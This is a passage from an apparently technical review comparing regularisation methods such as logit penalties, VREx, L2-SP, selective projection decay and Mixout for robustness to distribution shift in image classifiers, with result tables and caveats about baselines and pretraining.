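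The comparison includes VREx, which penalises differences in loss between training domains, and spectral decoupling. This makes it one of the few tests of the logit penalty on two architectures. For each method, the table gives the average result of the three networks, out of 20, that scored highest at level 4.

| Network and method | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
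| Small network, logit penalty | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 |
| Small network, VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, logit penalty | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

VREx's gain over ERM in the small network did not carry over to the ResNet-50. At noise level 4, VREx beat ERM by 12.3 points in the small network but trailed it by 32.8 points in the ResNet-50. The logit penalty beat ERM in both networks, but the size of its gain depended on the noise level. In the ResNet-50, it gained only 0.4 points at level 4 but 21.7 points at level 6.

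That last figure is uncertain, because the reported spread for ERM at level 6 is 14.6 points over only three networks. Choosing networks by their accuracy at level 4 also uses shifted data, although every method had the same access. The comparison does not isolate weight decay, so we can't tell how much of the gain stronger decay would have matched. The result is still encouraging for the logit penalty, and it agrees with the prostate cancer study, where the gains grew as the images became less like the training data.

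Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on maps of the image regions the networks used. The ERM network relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until the noise destroys them. The network that did best under the strongest noise relied more on the digit's overall shape. If they are right, a penalty that delays the learning of local details could have little effect under mild noise and a large effect once those details disappear.

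Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Training on very noisy digits also protected networks against milder noise, but training on strongly rotated digits could lower accuracy at small rotations. The usual CIFAR-10-C score, which Dauphin and Cubuk report, averages over severities, so it could hide a drop in accuracy at mild ones.

Differences between kinds of shift add to the problem. Li and colleagues cite work showing that methods which beat ERM under one kind of shift often do poorly under another. They also cite several large studies, including two from 2022 led by Olivia Wiles and Florian Wenzel, as evidence that most specialised methods barely improve on ERM.

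Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that training with random crops lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%, even though it improves ImageNet accuracy overall. Weight decay also harmed some classes. They measured ordinary test accuracy, but the same effect could stop a gain from carrying over to another dataset. Suppose a penalty raises accuracy by two points on most classes and lowers it by ten on the rest. Average accuracy would rise by 0.8 points if the harmed classes make up 10% of the images, but fall by 1.6 points if they make up 30%.

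### Pretraining changes the rival

Many tests on unseen domains, including DomainBed's, start from a pretrained network. Pretraining supplies features that the network could not have learned from the new training data, such as bird shapes on Waterbirds, so there is less for a penalty to improve.

How much pretraining helps depends on the shift. Li and colleagues fitted new linear layers to frozen features from CLIP and from ImageNet-trained networks. On clean digits, these did as well as networks trained from scratch. At the mildest level of noise, the accuracy of a CLIP ResNet-50 fell over 40 points more than that of the network trained from scratch. Under rotation, the pretrained networks did slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noisy images are rare in the pretraining data. Whether a penalty looks useful on a pretrained network could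 therefore depend on what the pretraining images contained.

Pretraining also changes which kind of weight decay is the right comparison. Ordinary decay pulls every weight towards zero. If pretraining has set a weight to 2 and the new task gives no reason to change it, decay still shrinks it and gradually erases what the network had learned. An older method, L2-SP, instead penalises the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

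(λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A feature penalty that beats ordinary decay on a pretrained network may do so only because decay towards zero is a poor choice there.

Tian, Huang and Kira, in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP is limited because it treats all layers alike. A strong penalty stops every layer from learning the new task, while a weak one doesn't restrain any layer enough. Their method, selective projection decay (SPD), checks each layer at every step and constrains it only when the gradient of the loss would move it back towards its pretrained weights, which suggests that the layer has moved too far.

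The further an update moves a layer from its pretrained weights, the more strongly SPD pulls it back. For example, if an update increases the distance from 1.0 to 1.1, SPD returns it to 1.0 with λ = 1 and reduces it to 0.9 with λ = 2.

The next table gives their results under shift. The ImageNet row averages four shifted test sets, including sketches and newly collected photographs. For DomainNet, they trained on one domain at a time and tested on the other five. The bottom row covers segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and the score measures overlap with the correct regions. The averages in the first two rows are calculated from the individual scores, because two of the paper's printed averages do not match those scores.

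| Test and network | Plain fine-tuning (%) | L2-SP (%) | SPD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted ImageNet sets, CLIP ViT-B | 46.0 | 46.1 | 50.1 |
| Unseen DomainNet domains, CLIP ViT-B | 30.9 | 30.6 | 37.3 |
| Corrupted images, segmentation, Swin-Tiny | 44.0 | 56.7 | 60.1 |

L2-SP did almost nothing in the two classification tests but added 12.7 points in segmentation. It also added 7.4 points on clean segmentation images, so much of that gain was not specific to the shift. How much the penalty appears to help can therefore depend on the task and the pretrained network.

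L2-SP barely helped on DomainNet, even when tuned. Tian and colleagues tried eleven non-zero penalty strengths on networks trained on clip art. The best scored 41.8% on other domains, compared with 41.3% with no penalty and 45.8% with SPD. L2-SP also reduced the distance from the pretrained weights, so that distance alone does not explain SPD's advantage, and which layers stay close seems to matter.

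WiSE-FT, an alternative that needs no penalty, averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones after training. It scored 55.8% on the shifted ImageNet sets, well above SPD, but its accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 83.7% to 80.9%.

These experiments used only transformers for images. Evidence for ResNets comes from Mixout, a related method that Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *High-Rate Mixout*, tested on DomainBed. At each training step, Mixout temporarily replaces a random share p of the weights with their pretrained values. For a linear model with squared error, a short calculation shows that this adds, for each weight w with pretrained value w₀ and input x, an average penalty of

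p/(1 − p) × x² (w − w₀)²

Mixout therefore resembles L2-SP, but it penalises changes more when they affect the output more. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when p = 0.5, 4 when p = 0.8 and 9 when p = 0.9.

Mixout needed different settings for each architecture, with a best rate of 0.8 for ResNets and 0.9 for vision transformers. In ResNets, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also replaced whole convolutional filters instead of individual weights, because neighbouring values in an image are so similar that information still gets through when only some weights change. With these settings, average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 67.8% to 69.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 65.4% to 66.3% for a small vision transformer.

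| Dataset | Gain over ERM, ResNet-50 (points) | Gain over ERM, ViT-S/16 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| VLCS | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| OfficeHome | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| TerraIncognita | +5.8 | +3.2 |
| DomainNet | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The pattern across datasets is similar for both networks, so here the dataset matters more than the architecture. TerraIncognita accounts for 86% of the ResNet-50's average gain, and without it the average gain would be only 0.2 points. TerraIncognita is also the noisiest dataset, and its 5.8-point gain is about 2.4 standard errors, based on three repeats.

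Neither study compared its method with a feature-norm penalty, but the DomainBed results suggest how such a penalty might perform against a stronger baseline. CORAL, the feature-matching method that did best in the original DomainBed study, scored 67.3%, slightly below the new ERM baseline. That baseline also beat ERM-NU's earlier scores on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 5.1 points. ERM-NU was trained with a different recipe, however, so it would have to be rerun with the newer one to show whether any of its gain remains.
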